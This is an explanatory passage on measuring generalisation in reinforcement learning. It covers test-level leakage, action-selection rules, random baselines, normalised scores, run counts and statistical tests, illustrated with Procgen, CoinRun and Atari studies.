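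The held-out rules may also be harder than the training rules. Pan chose them to be as varied as possible, and 22 of the 30 were chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns. In a small check with one episode per held-out rule, the planning program failed on all 22 chaotic rules and succeeded on two of the other eight. The drop in the agents' scores could therefore reflect the rules' difficulty as well as their novelty. Training new agents on the held-out rules, as Witty and colleagues did with their altered Amidar boards, would help separate the two effects.

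The paper's distance measure, the average share of wrong cells at the end of an episode, also needs caution because two of the reported figures conflict. For DQN with the training rules, the paper gives an average of 0.927, but it also reports that 13.2% of episodes ended with at most a tenth of the cells wrong. That would keep the average below 0.89 even if every cell was wrong in all the other episodes.

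### Finding where an agent goes wrong

Most tests record only whether the agent succeeded. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes a method that checks every step. It applies to families of tasks that change in a regular way from one task to the next. For example, a car must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its starting point moves one unit to the left with each new task.

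The researchers first use a planner to produce example journeys for the first few tasks, including some that end in a collision. They then train a neural network, called a *certificate*, to assign a number to each state in each task. The number should meet four conditions:

1. It is zero or higher at safe states in the examples.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the car reaches the goal.
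3. It is higher at the end of one task than at the start of the next.
4. It is negative at unsafe states.

Suppose the number starts at 10, falls by more than 0.5 at each step, and cannot drop below zero before the car reaches the goal. The car will then arrive within 20 steps without hitting anything. The paper proves that any example journey meeting the conditions completes its task.

The researchers evaluate an agent by running it on later tasks in the family and counting the states at which it violates a condition. In the car environments, agents trained on five tasks and were tested on 15 new ones. With two robot arms, they trained on four tasks and were tested on six new ones. Across ten repetitions, learning methods with a lower percentage of violations generally solved more of the new tasks.

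The violation count gives more detail than a success rate. If two agents each solve 2 of the 15 new tasks, the count can show that one made steady progress before failing near the goal, while the other set off in the wrong direction. This could help a developer decide what to fix.

However, the certificate can't replace the success rate. The proof covers only the example journeys, and the network was trained only on examples from the training tasks. It must generalise to the new tasks, so an apparent violation may be the certificate's error rather than the agent's, or the agent may have taken a good route that doesn't resemble the examples. Part of the correlation is built in, because the method counts every step after a collision as a violation. The method also depends on a planner that can already solve the training tasks, and Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that good demonstrations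 may be unavailable in complex environments.

### How test levels get used up

Even well-chosen test levels become less useful if researchers use them to make decisions about the agent. Suppose a researcher trains ten versions of an agent with different learning rates, tests them all on the held-out levels and reports the best score. No version has trained on those levels, but the reported score will still tend to be too high, because the best score is probably partly due to luck.

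Suppose, for example, that all ten versions have a true success rate of 0.60 and that the researcher measures each one on 100 levels. The standard error of each measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049.$$

The highest of ten independent measurements is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the expected reported score is about 0.60 + 1.54 × 0.049 ≈ 0.68. If all ten agents play the same test levels, their measurement errors are partly shared and the overestimate is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

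This is a form of *leakage*, in which information from the test influences the agent's design. Leakage also occurs when a researcher saves copies of the network during training and reports the one with the highest test score. Pan avoided this by fixing its reporting rule in advance. It evaluated its agents every 10,000 steps and always reported the average of the last three evaluations, even if an earlier one was better.

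The usual remedy is to split the levels into three sets. The agent learns on the training levels, the researcher compares settings and saved copies of the agent on separate *validation levels*, and the test levels stay unused until every choice is final. This is easy with a level generator. For example, seeds 0 to 499 could be used for training, 500 to 1,499 for validation and 1,500 to 2,499 for the test. If the test levels influence a decision, the researcher can generate new ones.

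A test of a systematic change is harder to replace. To reveal that CoinRun agents ignored the coin, validation levels would have needed it somewhere other than the right end. But a researcher who used such levels to fix the problem could no longer use moved coins to test how the agent handles an unforeseen change. Reserving different changes for different stages avoids this. In Obstacle Tower, which has five visual themes, a researcher could train on two, choose settings with a third and test on the last two.

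Choosing the training levels can leak information as well. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, trained agents on different selections from a game's five levels and compared their scores on all five. In their version of Zelda, agents learned poorly from the pair made up of the first two levels, apparently because these contained too many types of enemy. Only one of the pairs they tried produced agents that consistently completed levels. This is evidence that the choice of training levels matters, but anyone who adopted that pair because of its results on the remaining levels would need new levels for an unbiased test.

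### Hidden levels and hidden games

A competition can prevent much of this leakage by keeping its test levels secret. In the learning contest that Balla and colleagues describe, organisers chose three games, released two levels of each for training and kept three hidden. Even the best entries did no better than random play in the evaluation. In earlier contests, the organisers could not evaluate the top entries because levels of the same game came in different sizes and the networks accepted only one size. The winner of a 2019 contest averaged each visual feature over the whole image, as Impoola does, which lets a network accept an image of any size.

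What a test on hidden levels measures depends on how those levels differ from the training levels. In Missile Command, one of the games that Balla and colleagues studied, the first two levels contain only red missiles, while later levels add faster blue ones. An agent trained on the first two and tested on the rest would therefore face a new object and a new speed as well as new layouts. Organisers can state which properties change while keeping the levels secret.

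The organisers of the 2020 Procgen competition hid four whole games from the teams, then trained each team's program on those games before testing it. Like the Atari split between games, this tested whether a learning method and its settings carried over to new games, not whether a trained policy did.

Even when the test levels are secret, teams that can submit repeatedly and see their score each time can tune their programs to those levels. Organisers can slow this by limiting submissions, or avoid it by keeping a second hidden set for the final ranking. Publishing the test afterwards lets others check the results, but it also makes the levels available for training, including the pretraining of language models.

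## Which measurement choices change the reported gap?

Two researchers can test the same agent on the same held-out levels and report very different scores, because each has to decide how the agent picks its actions during the test, when in training to test it, and what to compare its score with. Keshari measured the effect of these choices in eight Procgen games.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each game and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million. The study used two networks, Impala and a variant that combines visual features at several scales. Three runs of each network gave six agents per game. Each score is an average over 384 episodes per agent.

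### Sampled actions or the most probable action

During a test, an agent with a policy like PPO's can *sample*, choosing each action with the probability the policy assigns it, or it can always take the most probable action (*greedy* selection). If the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.98, the two methods rarely choose different actions. If it gives "left" 0.40, "right" 0.35 and "up" 0.25, the sampling agent goes left about 40% of the time, while the greedy agent always goes left.

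The table shows mean test scores for the same agents under both rules. The random floor is the score of an agent that picks each of Procgen's 15 actions with equal probability on the same levels.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
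| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, where a robot digs for diamonds, sampling gave five times the random score, while greedy selection gave about half the random score. Sampling scored higher for all six agents. In FruitBot, greedy selection scored higher for all six. One possible reason is that FruitBot scrolls forward automatically, so a greedy agent cannot get stuck, and a random action may steer the robot into something harmful. Because the better method differs between games, no single correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other.

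The action rule also changes the gap between training and test scores. In Miner the gap was 7.48 − 5.93 = 1.55 with sampling and 1.21 − 0.60 = 0.61 with greedy selection. The greedy agent did worse than random play on new levels, but it would seem to generalise better if judged by the gap alone.

### How greedy selection can do worse than chance

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a simple example of how greedy selection can fail. An agent sees a picture of a clothing item and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when its answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer at every step. Two modified agents did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining categories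 in order of confidence. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, where they did not need a second guess.

Similarly, if an agent without memory walks into a maze wall and the picture stays the same, greedy selection makes it walk into the wall again. Sampling eventually produces a different move. Keshari considers this a plausible explanation but did not test it directly.

The study did test another explanation, that greedy selection can miss the most probable move when several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect. In Miner, three actions move the robot left. If a policy gives each of these a probability of 0.2 and "down" 0.3, left has a total probability of 0.6, but greedy selection chooses down. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and chose the most probable group. Scores fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. This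 is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the groups may have included actions that are not always equivalent. In StarPilot, where the action rule had made little difference, grouping lowered the average score by 3.2 points, although with six agents this could be chance.

Whether to sample actions or select them greedily depends on the training method and how the agent will be used. PPO trains a policy that samples its actions, so greedy selection tests a different policy derived from it. For a method such as DQN, which learns the value of each action, greedy selection is the trained policy. Someone who intends to deploy a greedy agent should test it that way. In any case, the experimenter needs to use the same rule on the training and test levels and report which one.

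### What the random floor reveals in Heist

Keshari trained new agents for 25 million steps in three of the games. In all three, the gap between training and test scores was larger than at 8 million steps, but the reasons differed between games. The agents sampled their actions for all scores in the table.

| Game | Training score, 8M → 25M | Test score, 8M → 25M | Gap, 8M → 25M | Floor on test levels |
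|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarPilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 | −2.66 |
| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 | 3.15 |

In StarPilot, the agents with more training were much better on new levels and better still on the training levels. In Heist, more training improved the score only on the training levels. A Heist level gives 10 points or nothing, so a test score of 3.00 means the agents finished 30% of new levels, while random play finished about 32%. The gap of 3.94 therefore measures how well the agents learned their training levels and gives almost no information about how much of that learning carries over to new levels.

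The floor should be measured on the training levels too, because one set may happen to be easier. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the test levels, a gap of 0.39 for an agent that had learned nothing. Subtracting each floor from the corresponding score gives

$$(6.94 - 3.54) - (3.00 - 3.15) = 3.55,$$

slightly less than the original gap. The difference between the two floors is small enough to be chance, but measuring them takes only minutes.

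Keshari's agents had an average test score of only 0.19 at 8 million steps, on Procgen's scale where 1 is roughly the best possible, so these results may not extend to stronger agents. The study used one algorithm, and six agents per game were too few to tell whether the BigFish and BossFight agents scored above the floor. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so length was not the only difference between them and the shorter runs. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that PPO can stop improving when it collects too little experience between updates, and that more parallel copies can prevent this.

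The Heist result, at least, does not seem limited to weak agents. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) lists scores, averaged over ten runs, for several methods after 25 million steps on 200 levels.

| Method in Heist | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| IDAAC | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| ExpGen | 9.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

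*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) introduces IDAAC, which is designed to reduce overfitting by training separate networks to choose actions and to predict future reward. In Heist, the gap between IDAAC's training and test scores is 2.7 points smaller than PPO's, but 1.6 of those points come from a lower training score. IDAAC's test score is close to the score Keshari measured for a random agent, although the two studies tested agents in somewhat different ways.

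ExpGen, Zisselman and colleagues' method, has twice the gap of IDAAC and more than twice the test score. It trains ten networks to collect reward and another to explore as much of a level as possible. When too few of the ten agree on an action, the exploring network takes over for a few steps. ExpGen's test score shows that agents can learn something from 200 Heist levels that carries over to new ones. It also suggests that varied behaviour during a test can help when an agent is unsure.

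### Procgen's normalised scores

Procgen already has a standard lower reference point. To average scores over games with different reward scales, Cobbe and colleagues convert each return *R* into

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

using fixed constants for each game. For most games, R~max~ is the highest possible return or an estimate of it. R~min~ is the score of an agent trained without being able to see the screen.

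In CoinRun, a random agent scores below 0 on this scale, although Trumpp and colleagues describe 0 as equivalent to a random policy. An agent that can't see may still learn a useful habit, such as moving right. R~min~ is 5 and R~max~ is 10, so the random agent's score of 3.28 becomes (3.28 − 5)/5 ≈ −0.34. An agent with a normalised score of 0 solves half the levels, while a random agent solves about a third.

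The unseeing agent is often a stricter standard than the random one. In Dodgeball, Keshari's agents scored 1.09, above the random agent's 0.47 but below the 1.5 that an agent can earn without using what is on the screen. Beating the random agent therefore doesn't show that an agent plays well. Earlier, Bellemare and colleagues compared their Atari agents with several simple programs, including one that chose the same action 95% of the time and a random action otherwise.

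Normalising both scores does not solve the problem with the gap, because R~min~ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{normalised gap} = \frac{R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{test}}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

For Heist at 25 million steps, the normalised gap is 3.94/6.5 ≈ 0.61. An agent with scores far above the minimum could have the same normalised gap.

Some papers instead report each score relative to PPO's. For BigFish, Zisselman and colleagues list scores of 2.9 for PPO and 18.5 for IDAAC, so IDAAC's score is about 640% of PPO's. On the fixed scale, the same scores are 0.05 and 0.45. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the fixed scale because a few games with ratios this large can dominate an average of PPO-relative scores.

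### Policy entropy as a warning sign

The choice of action rule matters most when a policy spreads its probability over many actions. *Entropy* measures this spread. For action probabilities *p~i~*, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one action has probability 1 and ln 15 ≈ 2.71 when all 15 actions are equally likely. High entropy late in training can look like a failure to learn.

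Keshari tested this idea by flagging every game in which the average entropy was 2.0 or more. This flagged six of the eight games, but in four of the six, including Miner (entropy 2.09), the agents clearly beat the random floor on new levels. The result for BossFight was inconclusive. The agents scored close to chance only in Heist, which had the highest entropy at 2.57.

Equivalent actions explain part of the measured entropy. An agent that puts all its probability on going left, but splits it equally among three leftward actions, has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of 0. Across the eight games, such splits accounted for 32% to 66% of the total. PPO's entropy bonus also rewards agents for spreading probability across actions.

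High entropy is a reason to check the action rule and the floor. Greedy selection pushed scores significantly below the floor in only two games, Miner and Heist, both of which the entropy test had flagged. Since the games differ in many other ways, this comparison cannot show that entropy was the cause.

### A fixed agent or a running average

Keshari tested one saved copy (a *checkpoint*) of each agent after training ended. Many researchers instead let the agent play test levels while it is still training and report its average return over recent episodes. The agent doesn't learn from the test levels, but its policy keeps changing between episodes. If its success rate rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.70 during the averaging period, the reported score is about 0.60, even though the final agent's success rate is 0.70.

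Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out how common these practices are. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-like agents. In nine, the test code did not explicitly set how actions were chosen. Six reported running averages; the code for *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), for example, averages the last 100 episodes.

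These six projects measured training scores in the same way, so their gaps compare equivalent measurements. The audit does not show that any published result is wrong, and it did not measure how far running averages differ from the scores of fixed checkpoints. That difference may often be small. With Procgen's usual easy settings, PPO collects 64 × 256 = 16,384 steps between updates, so 100 episodes of 500 steps would span only about three updates. A longer averaging period or a quickly changing policy would make the difference larger.

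A running average over the last episodes can show a decline in performance that an agent's best score during training would hide. Machado and colleagues give the example of an agent that played the Atari game Centipede well early in training but later lost most of its skill.

Scoring two algorithms by different procedures can reverse their ranking. On a set of 26 Atari games, the published scores for the algorithm CURL came from a procedure similar to taking the maximum score during training, while those for DER came from the end of training. CURL appeared better, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, DER did far better than CURL's published result.

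### Drawing the test levels again

Procgen draws a different selection of levels for each test unless the experimenter fixes the random seed. Keshari tested every agent on the same three random draws from the held-out levels, for 128 episodes per draw.

The choice of draw affected a comparison between the two networks in Heist. After 25 million steps, the Impala agents averaged 2.67 on new levels and the agents with the modified network averaged 3.34. The *p*-value for this difference, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across Keshari's three draws. Researchers often treat values below 0.05 as significant, so whether they reported a better network might have depended on which draw they used to test the same agents.

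The difference between the networks' gaps was more stable, with a *p*-value of at most 0.019 on every draw. But both networks' test scores were close to the random floor of 3.15, so even a reliable difference in their gaps is weak evidence that one generalises better.

Researchers can test all agents on the same levels so that chance differences between draws of levels don't affect the comparison. They can also average scores over several draws so that the result depends less on any one of them. But testing an agent on three draws still counts as one training run, because all three scores come from the same trained agent.

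## How many runs and test levels are enough?

In Keshari's Heist experiment, the same agents differed significantly on one draw of test levels but not on another. Chance also affects other steps of a train-test comparison, and the experimenter can reduce the variation from each step only by repeating that step. The number of runs and levels needed therefore depends on which step adds the most variation.

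### Four sources of chance

Two *runs* with identical settings start from different network weights, try different actions and collect different experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists less obvious sources of variation between runs, such as the order in which an algorithm reuses stored experience and small irregularities in how graphics processors calculate. By chance, the *training levels* may teach a skill well or badly, and the *test levels* may be easy or hard. An agent can also pass a level in one *episode* and fail it in the next, because it samples its actions or because monsters move at random.

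Suppose an experimenter trains *S* agents, each on its own set of training levels, and tests them all once on the same *L* test levels. The variance of the mean test score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{level}}^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{S L}.$$

σ~run~ is the standard deviation of the agents' true scores, meaning the scores they would get on an unlimited supply of test levels. It includes randomness from both the training run and the choice of training levels. σ~level~ measures how much the test levels differ in difficulty. σ~rest~ covers chance within an episode and differences in which levels suit which agents. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error.

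A thousand test levels will not make up for having only one run, because *L* does not appear in the first term. With twenty runs on ten test levels, the problem is too few levels, and adding runs will not fix it.

For one trained agent that solves 80% of 100 randomly drawn levels, with one episode on each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The agent's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 72% and 88%. Cutting the standard error to 2 points takes 400 levels, and cutting it to 1 point takes 1,600. Even then, the experimenter knows the success rate of only this agent, and a second run of the same method might produce a better or worse one.

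### More episodes on the same levels

Suppose an agent always solves 80% of the levels that a generator can build and never solves the rest. On ten test levels, its score has a standard error of about 13 points, whether it plays each level once or a thousand times, because every repetition gives the same result. If it plays 1,000 different levels once each, the standard error is 1.3 points.

Most agents are less predictable than this, so repetition helps somewhat. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran language-model agents ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks, the equivalent of levels here. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repetitions. The agent and the tasks stayed the same, so this spread comes from chance within episodes.

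If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample of such problems, a single pass over them has a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or about 2.1 points. Removing the episode luck leaves

$$\sqrt{2.1^2 - 1.5^2} \approx 1.5$$

points, which come from the choice of tasks. Further repetitions would bring the standard error down from 2.1 points towards 1.5 but no lower. Someone who cares only about those 500 tasks can ignore this remainder. Someone who wants to know how the agent handles such tasks in general needs more tasks. Where a generator can supply levels freely, the best use of each extra test episode is a new level.

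### Testing both methods on the same levels

A set of test levels that happens to be easy raises every agent's score. Testing two methods on the same levels removes much of this effect from the difference between their scores.

In an invented example, agent A solves 80 of 100 levels and agent B solves 70. If they played separate sets of levels, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.061.$$

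A's lead of 10 points is only 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. If both agents had instead played the same 100 levels, with A alone solving 12 and B alone solving 2, the difference on each level would be 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error would fall to √(0.13/100) ≈ 0.036, making the same lead 2.8 standard errors. Using the same levels would help less if the two agents tended to fail on different ones.

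Experimenters can also pair runs, for example by giving the first run of each method the same training levels. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) warns that using the same random-number seed for both agents may not achieve this. If one generator supplies all the random numbers, a larger network draws more of them to set its initial weights, so the two agents start from different situations. The paper recommends separate generators for the agent and the environment. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs runs by using the same 50 seeds for every method, then compares two methods by the mean of the 50 differences.

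### CoinRun's five runs

With 500 training levels, the Impala agents in the CoinRun study solved 80.25% of new levels, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points over five runs. The smaller Nature-CNN solved 70.54%, with a standard deviation of 0.62. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.07^2}{5} + \frac{0.62^2}{5}} \approx 0.55.$$

The difference of 9.7 points is more than 17 times its standard error. With only five runs, the standard deviations are uncertain, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval is too small. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two methods to vary by different amounts, uses a multiplier of about 2.4 here, which gives an interval of 8.4 to 11.0 points.

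With 100 training levels, Impala scored 66.58% (standard deviation 1.91) and Nature-CNN 66.79% (1.09). The difference is 0.2 points with a standard error of almost 1, so it could easily be due to chance. But this does not show that the networks are equally good, because the 95% interval runs from a 2.6-point lead for Nature-CNN to a 2.2-point lead for Impala.

Five runs were enough for the 500-level comparison partly because Cobbe and colleagues tested each agent for 10,000 episodes. If nearly every episode used a different level, luck in testing contributed a standard deviation of about 0.4 points to each Impala score. Most of the spread of 1.07 must then have come from training, and more test episodes would have reduced it little. With 100 test levels per agent, luck in testing would have contributed a standard deviation of about 4 points.

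### New training levels for each run, or one shared set

Each of the five CoinRun runs above used a new training set. Elsewhere in the paper, including the tests of regularisation, Cobbe and colleagues trained every run on the same 500 levels. The two designs support different conclusions.

When each run draws its own training levels, the spread between runs includes the effect of differences between those sets of levels. The average then estimates how well a method does when it trains on a random set of 500 levels from this generator.

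When all runs share one set, the spread covers only luck in the runs themselves. If σ~init~ is the standard deviation from that luck and σ~set~ the standard deviation from the choice of training levels, the variance of the mean due to training is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{init}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{set}}^2}{S} \quad \text{with new sets,} \qquad \frac{\sigma_{\text{init}}^2}{S} + \sigma_{\text{set}}^2 \quad \text{with one shared set.}$$

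Extra runs on a shared set never reduce the last term, and the reported standard deviation doesn't include it. A hundred runs could measure precisely how well a method does after training on those 500 levels, but they wouldn't show how well it would do after training on another 500.

When the methods being compared share one set of training levels, neither can score higher just because it was given better levels, but the set may still happen to suit one of them. In the CoinRun regularisation experiments, the large improvements would probably appear with other training sets too, but methods with similar scores might rank in a different order.

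Experimenters can get both benefits by drawing new training levels for each pair of runs and giving the same levels to both methods. If they draw new test levels for each pair as well, the differences between paired scores reflect every source of chance. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those differences divided by √*S*.

### How much do runs differ?

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random-number seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a *t*-test gave *p* = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will produce a large difference by chance, so the experiment shows that five-run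 averages can differ this much but not how often they do.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated how often tests at the 5% level find a difference between two groups of runs from the same algorithm, by repeatedly drawing both groups from a pool of 42 runs. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false alarms slightly more than 5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, gave them about 10% of the time, apparently because five runs represent the full range of outcomes poorly. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs in a single environment.

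A small number of runs can also miss occasional failures. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN did very badly in about 5% of its runs in a simple navigation task. The chance that ten runs include no such failure is 0.95^10^, or about 60%. An experimenter who sees ten good runs will overestimate the average and think the method is reliable. In this task, about 30 runs gave an accurate average. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few when scores are heavily skewed.

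They also distinguish uncertainty about the average from variation among agents. As runs accumulate, a confidence interval for the mean keeps narrowing, while a *tolerance interval*, which estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of trained agents, settles at a fixed width. The tolerance interval is more useful to someone who will train one agent and deploy it.

The same agent's score can also vary a great deal from one episode to the next. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games and had every agent play 100 times. One algorithm's Breakout agents averaged 209 points, but their scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. Another algorithm's Q\*bert agents tended to score either well above or well below their average of 2,425. With only a few episodes per agent, an experimenter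 could mistake this variation for a difference between runs. Choosing the agent with the highest single score would favour the most erratic one.

Clary and colleagues recommend testing each agent over many episodes and reporting the full distribution of results. This takes far less compute than training more agents, but the extra episodes don't count as extra runs, just as repeated draws of test levels don't. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, shows how little a few runs can establish. If none of eight succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%.

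Most of these experiments scored agents in the environment where they had trained. A train-test comparison has the same variation between runs, plus variation from which levels happen to be chosen.

### Choosing the number of runs

The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs and that the smallest difference worth detecting is Δ. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, each method needs about

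$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. Halving the difference to be detected therefore quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies a calculation of this kind to its own results. It concludes that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method and a gain of 2 points about a hundred. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. In CoinRun, where the standard deviation was nearer 1 point, the same formula suggests about four runs for a 2-point gain, although it is too optimistic for such small numbers. No single number of runs can suit every environment.

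Experimenters can estimate σ from a pilot study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten runs for the pilot, and Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20. They show that an unlucky pilot of five runs could lead an experimenter to plan 7 runs where 17 are needed. In one of their own comparisons, the chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed was 51% with five runs per method and 19% with ten.

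*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports a similar calculation, made after five runs did not distinguish its method from others in a noisy environment. If the other methods' worst cases were 1.5 times as bad as its own, the probability of detecting the difference would be 0.33 with five runs, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. These estimates are rough because they come from resampling only five runs per method. In the actual fifteen-run comparison, the method differed significantly from all four alternatives.

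The balance between runs and test levels also matters. The next table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of an 80% success rate when the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each agent plays its own newly drawn set of test levels, once per level.

| Runs | 100 levels per agent | 1,000 levels per agent | 10,000 levels per agent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
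| 10 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 levels cuts the error almost in half, and testing is usually cheap. Beyond that, only more runs help much.

### Averages over many games

Suites such as Procgen offer another way to reduce noise, because each method has several runs in every game and these can be combined. Agarwal and colleagues studied how best to do this. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results to imitate ordinary experiments. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs per game before its uncertainty became small, and few laboratories have the resources for that many.

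They recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. For 16 games with ten runs each, the experimenter pools the 160 normalised scores, discards the lowest 40 and the highest 40, and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme scores from dominating, as they can in an ordinary mean, and uses more of the data than a median.

They measure the uncertainty with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, they draw ten scores at random from the ten runs, allowing repeats, and then recalculate the interquartile mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing separately within each game keeps every game equally represented. The intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

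Several published improvements looked less certain under this kind of analysis. In a randomly chosen Procgen game, a newer method often had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method it reportedly improved on. In one case, the chance was 40% to 50%.

Patterson and colleagues point out that, within a single environment, the interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the runs, which may be the failures a user needs to know about. They consider it most useful across a collection of games, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. Even there, if an agent fails in the same four of 16 games in every run, the interquartile mean could discard all of those failures. A study of generalisation should also report the results for each game.

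The bootstrap also measures only the variation in what it resamples. If every agent plays the same 100 test levels, resampling the runs cannot reveal that those levels were unusually easy.

### Why gaps are noisier than scores

The variance of a gap is

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \text{Var}(\text{train}) + \text{Var}(\text{test}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\text{train}, \text{test}).$$

If the errors in the training and test scores are independent, their covariance is zero and the gap between the scores is noisier than either score. For example, if each score has a standard error of 3 points, the gap has a standard error of about 4.2 points.

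The errors in the training and test scores are often related, because both scores come from the same agents. In CoinRun-Platforms with 102,400 training levels, the training and test scores had standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.91 over three runs. If the scores were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 1.22. But an agent that learned to jump well probably scored higher on both sets, which would make the gap vary less between runs. An agent that memorised more would score higher on the training levels and lower on the test levels, which would make the gap vary more. The two separate standard deviations don't show which effect was larger, so experimenters should calculate the gap for each run and report the spread of those gaps.

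### Showing that one method generalises better

To claim that a method does better on new levels, an experimenter needs only to compare test scores. The claim that it *generalises* better, in the sense of losing less between training and test levels, requires a comparison of two gaps:

$$(\text{train}_B - \text{test}_B) - (\text{train}_A - \text{test}_A).$$

Statisticians call this an *interaction*, because it measures whether the effect of the method depends on which levels the agent plays. It combines four scores, so it is usually noisier than a comparison of test scores alone. For CoinRun with 500 training levels, Impala's gap was 8.4 points smaller than Nature-CNN's. The standard error is about 0.6 if the errors are independent, so this is strong evidence that the gaps differ.

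Comparing two methods' train-test gaps requires a test of the difference between them, but researchers often test each gap separately instead. Suppose method A has a gap of 3 points and method B a gap of 6, each with a standard error of 2. Only B's gap is significantly above zero, which makes A look better. But the gaps differ by 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers make the same mistake when they find a significant advantage on test levels but not on training levels and conclude that the method mainly improves generalisation.

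A significant interaction doesn't guarantee a better agent either. Keshari compared two networks in StarPilot after 25 million training steps, with nine runs each. Their train-test gaps differed significantly (*p* = 0.010), but only because their training scores differed. Their test scores were practically the same (*p* = 0.90).

The result can also depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If a method cuts the failure rate from 4% to 2% on training levels and from 40% to 20% on test levels, the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to 18, but the failure rate has halved on both sets. Reporting all four scores lets readers judge which description fits.

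### Many games, many chances to be wrong

Even a correct test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where no difference exists. If a researcher uses independent tests to compare two equally good methods in each of Procgen's 16 games, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^16^, or about 56%.

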